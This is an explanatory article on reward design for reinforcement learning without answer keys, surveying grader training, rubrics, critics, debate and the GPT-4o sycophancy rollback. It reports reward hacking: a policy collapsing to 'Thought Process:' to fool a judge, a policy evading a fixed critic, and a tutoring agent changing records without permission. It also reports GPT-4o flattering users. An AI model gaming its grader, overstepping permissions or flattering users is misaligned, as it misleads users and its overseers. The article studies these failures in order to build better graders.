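In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned initial experiments for AI safety research proposals, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. For each method, the table shows how much of the gain from training directly on the expert's marks it recovered, and how much it reduced the expert's grading.

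| How the grader learned | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| From the expert's grading instructions alone | 8% | 39% |
| From a rubric based on the critiques | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer gradings | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on a smaller set of critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on a larger set of critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

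Rewriting the rubrics after the first round brought little further improvement, and on research plans the rubrics did no better than the plain instructions. Ye and Benton suggest that once a policy has trained against a grader, it becomes harder to correct the grader's judgement by changing its prompt.

The written comments mattered more than the marks. A grader trained only to predict the expert's marks, on as much data as the larger set, let the policy over-optimise within 200 steps in every round. Another grader received the critiques without the marks. It wrote its own assessments with a critique in view, then learned to write them without it. This recovered about 80% of the gain, as much as the same amount of data with both critiques and marks. Liu and colleagues had similarly found that their graders stayed reliable only if they had learned how the reference grader reasoned.

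Comments on newer stories also mattered. Ye and Benton restarted the story training from the beginning with graders from different rounds. Graders given critiques of the partly trained policy's stories recovered the whole gain, but the grader given only critiques of the untrained policy's stories did not. Experts therefore need to see the kind of answers a policy writes late in training, which don't exist before training starts.

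Even the smallest fine-tuning run on stories began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 in each later round. At ten minutes each, the first batch would take a person 500 hours. Human experts might also have to supply more critiques than Claude did, because their judgments may be less consistent. When Claude Opus 4.1 marked the same story repeatedly, its marks usually varied by only 4 or 5 points, whereas the researchers in TASTE often disagreed about which of two proposals was better.

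The expert model, Claude, also judged the final results, and no person checked whether the stories or plans had improved. The experiments therefore measure how much expert input a policy needs to learn to produce answers that Claude judges to be good. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. They also set the 100% mark by hand, stopping the direct training when the policy's answers became too repetitive.

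### Finished writing and edits

Experts have already published a lot of good writing, which developers can use without asking for new comments. In the Meta report *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether LLM judges recognise such writing as good. They removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then judged each pair of original and replacement in both orders.

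The judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 generated for each paper, the AI-written section scored higher every time. Li and colleagues assumed that the published section was better. This assumption is reasonable for most pairs but probably not all, since the experts in LitReview Arena preferred human drafts 77% of the time.

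The generated rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. They therefore rewarded the models for condensing the whole paper into one section and penalised the human authors for leaving things out on purpose. Medical rubrics that mostly reward inclusion had a similar effect on doctors' questions.

Li and colleagues then used the published human-written sections to correct the rubrics, a method they call RL-XAR (reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics). One model writes a rubric for each paper from a general instruction. A second model checks which human sections scored below the AI-written ones and revises the instruction so that the human sections score higher. In a trial with 13 papers, seven revisions raised the average score of human sections from 3.4 to 5.0 and lowered that of AI-written sections from 7.6 to 2.7, measured on papers not used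 in the revisions. The revised rubrics rewarded a section for staying within its purpose and having well-chosen details.

The team trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 sections from 561 papers, and a much larger Qwen model applied the rubrics. After the first round of training, they developed new rubrics to catch the remaining faults, trained again, and developed a third set for testing only. GPT-5.6 applied all three sets in the final test, where a score of 10 means the model matched the original authors.

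| Rubrics | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, used in both rounds | 8.1 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| Second set, used in the second round | 10.4 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Third set, never used in training | 8.4 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

The first round raised the score on the rubrics used in training, lowered it on the second set and left it unchanged on the third. Most of that gain was specific to the first rubrics. The score of 9.6 on the third set is better evidence of improvement, and it matches the best score any other model in the test got on that set. But the untrained model had already scored above the human authors on the second set, so rubrics that distinguish human writing from one model's drafts may not identify good writing in general.

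Two small blind tests support the result. The researchers preferred the trained model over the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers, and by 19 to 1 on continuations of published stories. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that they had "solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that this claim rests on 38 human judgements.

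Margins this wide are unlikely to be luck, even with so few comparisons. A bigger weakness is that the judges had designed the training and knew which faults it was meant to remove, so they may have recognised the trained model's work or favoured the qualities their rubrics rewarded. They also compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so the results don't show whether it writes as well as the human authors.

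The story rubrics also failed to detect that training had doubled the average sentence from 13 words to 27. The human authors averaged 17. When the team added a small program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, punctuation and paragraphing, the average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed the same. For properties like these, a mechanical comparison with expert text was more reliable than the judge.

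The method worked much less well on Wikipedia articles. Training raised the score from 2.7 to 4.0, compared with 8.9 for GPT-5.6 and 10 for the human text. Li and colleagues partly blame the judge used in training. The model received only an article's title and a section heading, so the task may also have depended more on knowledge, and rewards for good writing cannot teach a model facts it has never learned.

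A finished text differs from an AI draft in many ways, and a grader has to learn which of them matter. Edits to a draft leave fewer differences to consider. Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that trained writers had improved, with about eight edits to each. They trained a small reward model on 1,000 of these to prefer the edited version and to predict the scores given before and after editing. They tested it on 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five collections. The table compares it with the AI-text detector Pangram and OpenAI's o3.

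| Pairs to judge | Reward model | Pangram | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text and AI imitations | 99.8% | 100% | 67.7% |
| Long stories by people and AI | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.4% |
| Two human-written passages | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% |
| AI answers ranked by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% |
| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

The average overstates how much the reward model learned about quality, because a program that only detects AI text can reach 65%. The reward model's clearest advantage was on edited drafts, which closely resemble its training data. It was no better than o3 at choosing between two human-written passages.

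Professional writers tested the reward model more directly. A model wrote 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, and the reward model picked the best edit of each draft. Nine writers then ranked the original draft, a random edit and the reward model's choice, with three writers ranking each set. The reward model's choice ranked 1.58 on average, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. Across all pairs, the writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, rising to about 80% when its scores differed by more than three points on a ten-point scale.

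These writers were independent of the research team, so this is stronger evidence about people's preferences than Meta's blind tests. However, Chakrabarty and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among finished edits. Choosing the best of 20 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 2, by the formula Gao and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much further, and this reward model might not stay reliable at that distance.

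### Criteria collected once and reused

A research paper records the problems its authors faced and how they solved them, so it can supply criteria for judging other people's plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had one model extract a research goal, a list of criteria and a sample solution from each paper. A second model selected the best material and kept ten criteria per goal. Machine-learning papers alone supplied 6,872 training goals, and no expert had to write anything new.

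The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, received only the goal and wrote a plan. An unchanged copy of the same model graded the plan against the criteria. For each criterion, the grader listed any faults in the relevant part of the plan, such as vagueness or a poor justification, and gave credit only if it found none. The reward was the share of criteria the plan met. Plans kept getting longer in early runs, so the researchers penalised those over a fixed length.

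Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the research goals and approved 84% of the extracted criteria. Unlike most of the medical rubric studies, this study has human evidence that training improved the answers, though the experts judged the plans without running them. For medicine and other sciences, a panel of leading models judged the plans and found relative improvements of 12% to 22%.

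The grader here was no stronger than the policy, but it had information that the policy lacked, so the policy could learn from criteria it might not have generated itself. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the bottleneck claim, unless "what the grader can recognise" includes whatever experts have written down for it.

Experts can also supply criteria by grading a small sample and explaining their grades. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this at the investment company Vanguard. They trained a small model to reword questions so that a search system would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 reworded questions and explained what made some better than others. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria:

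- it keeps the meaning of the question (35% of the score);
- it keeps important names and numbers (25%);
- it is more specific (25%);
- it is well formed (15%).

An LLM judge scored each criterion from 0 to 2, and the reward combined these scores with a mechanical score for the documents found. Training covered about 79,000 questions with eight rewordings each, or roughly 6,000 graded rewordings for each one an expert had seen.

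| Reward | Groups in which scores differed | Questions with the answer in the top three results |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | – | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search score and experts' criteria | 44–45% | 73.6–74.0% |

The graded search score removed many of the ties that give GRPO no learning signal. But the model did better than the original questions only when the reward included the experts' criteria. Two outside LLM judges also rated the answers slightly higher.

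The researchers tested the method on a public set of general questions with known answers, so the result can be checked mechanically, unlike those of most of these studies. But the test doesn't show whether 100 expert grades would be enough for financial documents, where the experts' specialised knowledge would matter more.

### Judgements that experts cannot explain

Rubrics can include only what experts can put into words. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that investors at the hedge fund Bridgewater find easy to do but hard to explain. One task is to decide whether a news article matters to a senior investor. An article about a US threat of new tariffs on China matters, but one about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland does not, although both concern finance and geopolitics.

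Leading models given simple instructions matched the investors' answers about half the time across six tasks. Detailed instructions from the experts raised the best model's accuracy to 78.2%. The team then trained Qwen3-235B on labelled examples, using Thinking Machines Lab's software and with the lab's help. The trained model reached 84.7% accuracy on examples kept out of training. Bridgewater calculates that this is 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best model made with detailed instructions.

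Cheaper, non-expert workers first produced most of the labels, and many were wrong. To find the errors, the team trained a model on these labels and had it relabel the same examples. Experts reviewed only the examples where the model's label differed from the original. This catches isolated errors well, because a model tends to learn the general pattern and miss the exceptions. It is worse at catching mistakes that the workers made consistently, because the model will learn and reproduce them.

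Ye and Benton also tried sending the expert the stories that the grader marked inconsistently, or on which it disagreed most with the expert. They found no advantage over a random selection. This is compatible with Bridgewater's result, because Bridgewater was correcting wrong labels in a large collection, while Ye and Benton were choosing a handful of examples for a grader's prompt.

Some of the rise from 78.2% to 84.7% may have simpler causes than the model learning judgement that experts can't express. Three of the six tasks involve finding where standard text begins or where the original analysis ends, and training may mostly have taught the model Bridgewater's conventions for these. The training method also mattered, as drawing each batch from a single task and rotating through the six tasks improved accuracy by about 12% over mixing tasks within each batch. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude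 failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the companies ran the evaluation themselves and have a commercial interest in the result.

Labels like these let a program check answers to questions of taste, but only when the answers are short. For example, a program can compare a model's judgment of whether an article is relevant with an investor's label. Longer work, such as a new 1,000-word analysis, has no label to check its quality against, so it still needs a grader that can apply the experts' standards to text they have never seen.

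### Whether the limit has only moved

A sceptic can reply that these methods replace one limit with another, because the policy can now learn only what the experts wrote or noticed, and only as well as the grading model can apply it.

RL-XAR improves its rubrics by making them score human text above the policy's text, and it stops when it can find no more differences. If the policy wrote a better section than the original authors, the method would look for criteria that ranked the policy's section lower. Because the method relies on the human text being better, poorer examples would leave a strong model with little to learn. The learned rubrics scored high-quality human papers 1.39 points above GPT-5.6's versions, but low-quality papers only 0.37 points above them.

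Edits have the same limitation. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that a reward model trained on improved AI drafts had not fully learned to reward better human writing. They had to add 180 paragraphs by published writers, at least half of them by prize-winning authors, before using it to compare those authors with AI models. Criteria from papers can also favour the original researchers' method. One research goal in the Meta study was to improve the instructions that AI models read before using software tools. One criterion required a trial-and-error method because the paper had used one, so a plan with a better alternative would lose that point.

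Good criteria aren't enough if the grader is too weak to apply them. When Qwen3.5-27B judged stories and Wikipedia articles with the learned rubrics, it still scored the AI-written text above the human text on average, while three stronger judges did not. However, the research-plan study shows that a grader only as strong as the policy can be good enough for some tasks.

A policy might surpass the individual experts who helped train it, so the sceptic's reply is weaker if it denies this. Agreement rates in TASTE suggested that one researcher reaches the best verdict about 87% of the time. If three such researchers made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 95% of the time, so a grader that learned the majority view could be more reliable than any of them. Thousands of papers also contain more methods than one researcher knows. Neither advantage removes mistakes that the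 experts share, and Bansal and colleagues warn that a few experts' blind spots can spread through a model trained on their criteria.

Fresh comments leave the most room for improvement because experts respond to what the policy has written and can notice faults they would never have thought to put in a rubric. Improvement is still limited by what experts can recognise when they see it, which is the discernment ceiling with people in place of the model. Ye and Benton's results suggest that expert input can bring a policy much closer to the expert's standard than an unaided LLM judge can. However, their expert was far stronger than the policy, so they did not test what happens once the policy's work is as good as the expert's.

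## Training runs that give the grader something to check

Comments and examples from experts can improve a grader's judgment, but the reward still depends on a judgment of the whole answer. Developers can instead give the grader an easier task. A model that cannot judge the overall quality of a medical report may still be able to check whether the diagnosis matches a specialist's, or whether one sentence in the report is true.

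### Matching a reference answer

A simple program can check an answer against a key only when both take a predictable form, such as a single number. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model for the comparison instead. The model receives the question, the last step of the policy's response and a reference answer, and judges whether the two answers match. They report that strong models agree closely with human evaluators on this narrow task.

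In experiments first published in 2025, Su and colleagues used Chinese college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. They removed the multiple-choice options, so the policy had to write its own answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter policy, on 30,000 of the questions. The table shows its accuracy on other questions from the same collection, using the better of two scoring methods for each grader.

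| How the policy trained | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 15.0% |
| Imitating the reference answers | 23.1% |
| A rule that looks for the reference text in the response | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B compares the response with the reference | 30.3% |
| A 7B grader, trained on Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts, does the same | 31.2% |

Qwen2.5-72B answered only 22.6% of these questions correctly on its own, so the policy outscored a grader ten times its size. The reference answers supplied the knowledge the grader lacked. However, Qwen2.5-72B also graded the final test, so the policy may have gained some of its score by exploiting the grader's mistakes.

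The 7-billion-parameter grader's advantage over the rule grew with more training. When the number of questions rose from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the grader but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule. The rule misses correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, and it can credit a wrong answer that contains the reference text.

A judge with a reference answer can still accept responses that don't attempt an answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. In one, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly accepted responses that consisted of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 67% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 15% of the time. When a policy trained against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its responses became just the words "Thought Process:". Another team prevented the collapses it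 had seen before by training its judge to reject such responses. But a new search found strings that the improved judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

The references also have to be right. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced correct references with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

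Matching works best when a question has one short, correct conclusion. A legal essay that reaches the expert's conclusion by a bad argument would get full marks, and one that reaches a better conclusion would get none. A developer can avoid the second problem by having the grader judge whether a response is better than the reference. The grader for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a released model, compares each open-ended response with a fixed reference response in this way. A policy can then earn credit for beating the reference, but the grade is again an overall judgment.

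### Rewarding reasoning that makes the reference likely

Some methods use a reference answer without any judge. The policy writes out its reasoning, and a program then calculates the probability that the policy would write the reference answer next. Good reasoning about a diagnosis, for example, should make the correct diagnosis more probable.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, built a method called JEPO on this idea. Write x for the question, c for a piece of reasoning, a* for the reference answer and π for the policy's probabilities. The natural goal is to raise the overall probability of the reference, averaged over all the reasoning the policy might write. Training normally works with the logarithm of this probability, and a few samples of reasoning do not give an unbiased estimate of how to improve it. JEPO therefore raises a quantity that is easier to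 estimate and can never exceed the goal:

log E[ π(a*|x, c) ] ≥ E[ log π(a*|x, c) ]

Here E means the average over the policy's reasoning. The left side is the goal, and the right side is a lower bound on it. Suppose one piece of reasoning gives the reference a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.02. The average probability is 0.26, and its logarithm is −1.35. The average of the two logarithms is −2.30. If training raises the average of the logarithms to −1, the logarithm of the average must be at least −1 as well.

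The two sides are equal when every chain of reasoning makes the reference equally likely. Tang and colleagues narrowed the difference by averaging the probabilities from several samples before taking the logarithm, which gave better results. Each update reinforces the reasoning that made the reference more likely than the other samples did, and trains the policy to write the reference after its reasoning.

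On competition mathematics, JEPO reached about the same test accuracy as training with a program that checked the answers. In a harder collection, at least 40% of the training answers were ones the program could not check. JEPO could learn from all the answers, and it ended slightly ahead when an LLM judge helped mark the test. On mathematical proofs, JEPO made the reference proofs more probable than imitation training did. Tang and colleagues did not grade the model's own proofs, so the result does not show that the model became better at proving things.

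A later comparison suggests that JEPO adds little on long answers. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested JEPO and several related methods on two sets of mathematics problems with checkable answers and two sets of long-answer tasks without them. Rewards based on log-likelihood matched or slightly beat ordinary right-or-wrong rewards on the checkable problems. On long answers, they did only about as well as training the model to imitate the reference answers. The model's reasoning also shrank to almost nothing and stayed short, so the training had largely turned into imitation. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse.

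Rewards based on the plain probability of the reference answer did not work at all on long answers. If the policy gives each token of a 500-token reference a probability of 0.8, the whole text's probability is below 10⁻⁴⁸. Better reasoning might raise each token's probability to 0.81. The total would still be practically zero, but its logarithm would rise from about −112 to −105, which is enough to learn from.

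A policy may also get a low reward for a correct answer because its wording differs from the reference, as when it says "heart attack" and the reference says "myocardial infarction". *RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the reference's tokens instead of multiplying them, so one unexpected word lowers the reward less. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, their product is 0.008 but their average is 0.60. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) has the policy write an answer first, then measures how likely the reference becomes given that answer, so a partly correct answer can get partial credit.

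All these methods need a reference worth matching. The rest of a published short story is only one of many good continuations of its first page, so making it more probable gives the policy little information about which other continuations are good.

### Checking one suspected error

A biography has no single right wording, but a tool can check its claims. Checking every claim takes a lot of work, since an eight-sentence biography contains about 30. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, the *critic*, to pick out the one claim most likely to be wrong.

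The method relies on a simple fact: an answer passes every check if it passes the one it is most likely to fail. In symbols, training looks for

max over policies, min over critics, of E[ R(prompt, answer, check) ]

where R is 1 if the answer passes the check that the critic chose and 0 if it fails. The policy is rewarded for answers in which the critic finds no real error, and the critic is rewarded for finding one.

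One example is an eight-sentence biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud. Before training, the critic flagged the first sentence, with the claim that Wadud is not a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. After training, it flagged the sixth sentence, which called Wadud the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, with the correction that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York.

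The outside tool, which Wu and colleagues call the validator, handles such an objection in two steps:

1. It checks that the sixth sentence really makes the claim, so the critic cannot win by inventing an error.
2. It looks up the claim in Wikipedia and returns true or false.

If the claim is false, the biography scores 0 and the critic scores 1. The policy writes ten biographies of each person, and training makes those that passed more likely than those that failed. The critic trains the same way on its successful and unsuccessful objections.

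These are the results for Qwen3-8B on biographies of 50 people who were not in the training set:

| Training method | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65% | – |
| A fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72% | – |
| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 87% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 89% | 76,800 |

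RLAC did at least as well as checking every claim, and it used less than a fifth as many checks. In a similar test on medical conditions with a smaller model, RLAC raised the share of correct claims from 91% to 95.5%, compared with 94.5% for checking every claim. The tool that settled disputes in training also graded the final test, so any mistake it makes about Wikipedia would affect both.

The gain depended on reliable checks. When the team replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ended slightly below its starting point. Continuing to train the critic also mattered. Against a fixed critic, the policy reached a high share of correct claims by making fewer claims. It made 17.8 correct claims per biography, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with a critic that kept learning. In programming, the tests proposed by the fixed critic exposed real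 bugs 42% of the time at first and 34% later, because the policy had learned to avoid the bugs those tests caught.

The method catches only faults that a tool can confirm. It cannot penalise the biography for leaving out Wadud's most important book, because the validator checks only claims that are in the text. Wu and colleagues expect the approach to extend to stories. It would suit a story's internal facts, such as whether a character who died in chapter two speaks in chapter five, better than the quality of its ending, because there is no reference like Wikipedia for settling whether an ending is convincing.

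### Critiques and debates without an outside tool

When no tool can settle an objection, a person or an LLM judge has to decide whether it is fair, which may still be easier than finding the fault unaided. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI trained a model to point out errors in code. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to those written by people 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

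In a debate, two models defend opposing answers, and each can win by exposing the other's mistakes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. A program confirmed which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Debate raised the accuracy of LLM judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%.

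Much of this gain probably came from the quotations, which gave the judges information they lacked. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found a similar benefit when only the debaters could read the text. When the judge already had all the information, as in mathematics and logic problems, debate only sometimes did better than letting the judge answer alone. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found that people with little reading time did no better after seeing arguments for both sides.

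These experiments tested judges but did not train a policy on their verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* did train a policy this way, and the policy overtook its judge, but this experiment too used questions with known answers.

Debate seems most useful when a disagreement depends on something one side can show the judge, such as a line in a contract or a faulty step in a proof. It is less useful when people weigh the same facts differently. Discussion did not raise agreement among the researchers in TASTE, who often had different priorities or different expectations of a technique. Two models debating a research proposal could state those expectations clearly, but the judge would still have to guess which was right.

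### Checking what an agent leaves behind

AI agents take actions as well as write text, and a program can often check the results. In *Learning What to Change*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) studied a tutoring agent that keeps a student's files, practice records and reminders, and a profile of what the student has mastered. In one case, a student asked for help with conditional probability. The agent wrote an accurate handout, then recorded a learning event, which updated the student's profile as if the student had completed some work.

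An LLM judge reading the handout would miss this mistake. Before training, the agent's teaching passed the judge's assessment in 169 of 180 trials, but in 77 of those the agent had made a mistake in its actions, such as changing records without permission or saving a study plan before asking how much time the student had.

Wang and colleagues therefore saved a snapshot of the workspace before and after every action. A program compared the snapshots with a hidden list of required and forbidden changes. The reward was

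reward = 0.35T + 0.35P + 0.30J, or 0 after any serious violation

T is the share of required changes the agent made, P is the share of steps it took in the right order, and J is an LLM judge's score for the teaching. All three range from 0 to 1.

In one task, a student wants a three-day plan for revising statistical charts and asks not to get reminders. The agent has to ask about the student's goal and how much time they have each day before it saves the plan. If it does everything correctly and the judge gives the plan 0.8, the reward is 0.94. If it also sets a reminder, the reward is zero, however good the plan is.

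After training on 1,000 tasks, the agent's rate of complete success, weighted by task type, rose from 51% to 81%. Its teaching passed in 93.9% of trials both before and after training, so almost all the improvement was in what the program checked. The base model's teaching already passed so often that a pass-or-fail test could not show much improvement. The team did not test each part of the reward separately.

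The agent also learned to leave records alone more easily than it learned to choose the right changes. It succeeded in all 30 trials that asked for an explanation, where the right course was usually to change nothing. It still succeeded in only 12 of the 30 trials that asked it to diagnose a student's mistake and decide which parts of the profile to change. On the small sets of tasks that asked it to change preferences or reminders, its successes fell from 6 out of 6 to 4 out of 6.

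Snapshots also cannot show whether the student learned anything. The students in these experiments were scripts, and Wang and colleagues say that measuring learning would require long studies with real people.

### Waiting for the result

Some work can be checked only later, when it becomes clear whether a forecast came true or a patient recovered. Forecasts are the simplest case because a formula can score them. A common choice is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

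Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. One answer forecasts 60% and another forecasts 80%:

| Result | Penalty for 60% | Penalty for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| It happens (60% of the time) | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| It does not happen (40% of the time) | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The accurate forecast has the lower penalty on average, but the overconfident one has the lower penalty six times out of ten. The average difference in penalty would reach twice its standard error after about 100 independent questions of this kind.

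GRPO can turn this noise into a bias. In a group containing just these two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation gives the forecast with the smaller penalty an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however much the penalties differ. The overconfident forecast gets the smaller penalty more often, so training would favour it. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division, which removes this bias.

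Waiting for real outcomes also slows training. The tutoring agent needed 250 updates, each based on attempts by the latest version of the policy. If every update had to wait three months for exam results, training would take more than 60 years. In forecasting, developers can avoid the wait by using questions whose answers are already known, provided the model has not read the answers. Past medical records are less useful because, when the policy recommends a different treatment from the one the patient received, they don't show what would have happened under it.

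GRPO needs repeated attempts at each task, so Wang and colleagues restored identical copies of the workspace and let the agent try each task eight times. Nobody can restore a patient or a court case this way. Brown (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, suggests building simulators, where developers control the starting point and can ensure a solution exists. The policy then learns what works in the simulator, so any mistake in how the simulator represents patients or judges becomes a mistake in the reward.

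Brown, who works at Prime Intellect, a company that sells training tools, also describes a way to learn from past actions without a formula. Several models review an agent's completed work and use later events to identify its mistakes. Developers then turn those findings into rubric questions that a cheaper grader can apply to new work. If an agent issued a refund and the customer complained the next day that the amount was wrong, one question could be whether the agent had checked the original payment.

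Hindsight gives a judge evidence that did not exist when the agent acted, so a model may recognise mistakes that it would have made itself. But hindsight can also mislead a judge who knows that an event happened into preferring an 80% forecast to a 60% one, even when 60% was the better estimate. Brown notes that agreement among the models does not guarantee that they are right. The talk presents hindsight as a working practice, and measuring how much it adds would require a controlled comparison with ordinary judging.

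### What each method leaves to judgement

The methods leave different parts of the same task unchecked. Suppose a policy writes a memo advising an employee whether to sue over a dismissal:

| Method | What it can check | What is left to unaided judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a reference | Whether the advice agrees with an expert's | Whether the argument is sound |
| Likelihood of a reference | How probable the reasoning makes the expert's memo | Whether a different memo would be as good or better |
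| A critic with a tool | Whether a cited case exists and contains a quoted passage | Whether the memo missed an important case |
| Debate | Whether the quotations are genuine | Which side has the stronger argument |
| Checking the state | Whether the agent saved the memo and left other clients' files alone | Everything about the advice |
| Waiting for the result | Whether the employee won | Whether suing was wise given what was known |

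Developers could check more of the memo by combining the methods, but they could not use any combination in the table to determine how persuasive the argument is or how much risk this client should take. On those questions, the policy still depends on what its grader can recognise.

A judge that supplies a small share of the reward can still have a large influence on training. By the last 20 updates, about 95% of the tutoring agent's training attempts succeeded. If successes were independent, about 64% of groups would have had eight successes out of eight. The mechanical scores in such a group are nearly identical, so most of the difference in reward comes from the judge. Because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, the judge's 30% share can determine almost the whole update.

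## What released systems show

Companies that train public chatbots combine many reward signals, and adding one changes how much the others count. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within a week.

### The GPT-4o update

The updated GPT‑4o flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

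OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on rewards for several qualities, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the update weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

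Suppose a user wants to spend their savings on a weak business idea. A candid reply scores 7 on the main reward and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 8. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total, the candid reply wins by 6.4 to 5.6. If it counts for 60%, the same scores make the flattering reply win by 6.2 to 5.8.

The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the new reward is a likely but unproven cause.

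None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The model did well on fixed sets of questions, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this one probably had the same bias as the new reward. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI released the model because it gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions.

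OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see the problem in early use and feedback. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release because of testers' impressions even when user trials looked good.

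The episode is good evidence that a grader can bias a policy. The fault became obvious within days, so it is not evidence of a limit on what people can recognise. But someone rating a single pleasant answer probably has little chance of noticing a habit that stands out over many conversations.

### A quirk that spread beyond its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, a smaller bias that went unexplained for months. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and rose again with GPT-5.4.

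OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin than to answers to the same problem that didn't. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as other answers.

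OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, which can strengthen a habit further, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model had started training before anyone identified the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

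Many hopes for tasks without answer keys depend on models carrying over skills from tasks that developers can reward well. The goblin case shows that models can also carry over a grader's quirks.

### A training report that includes the failures

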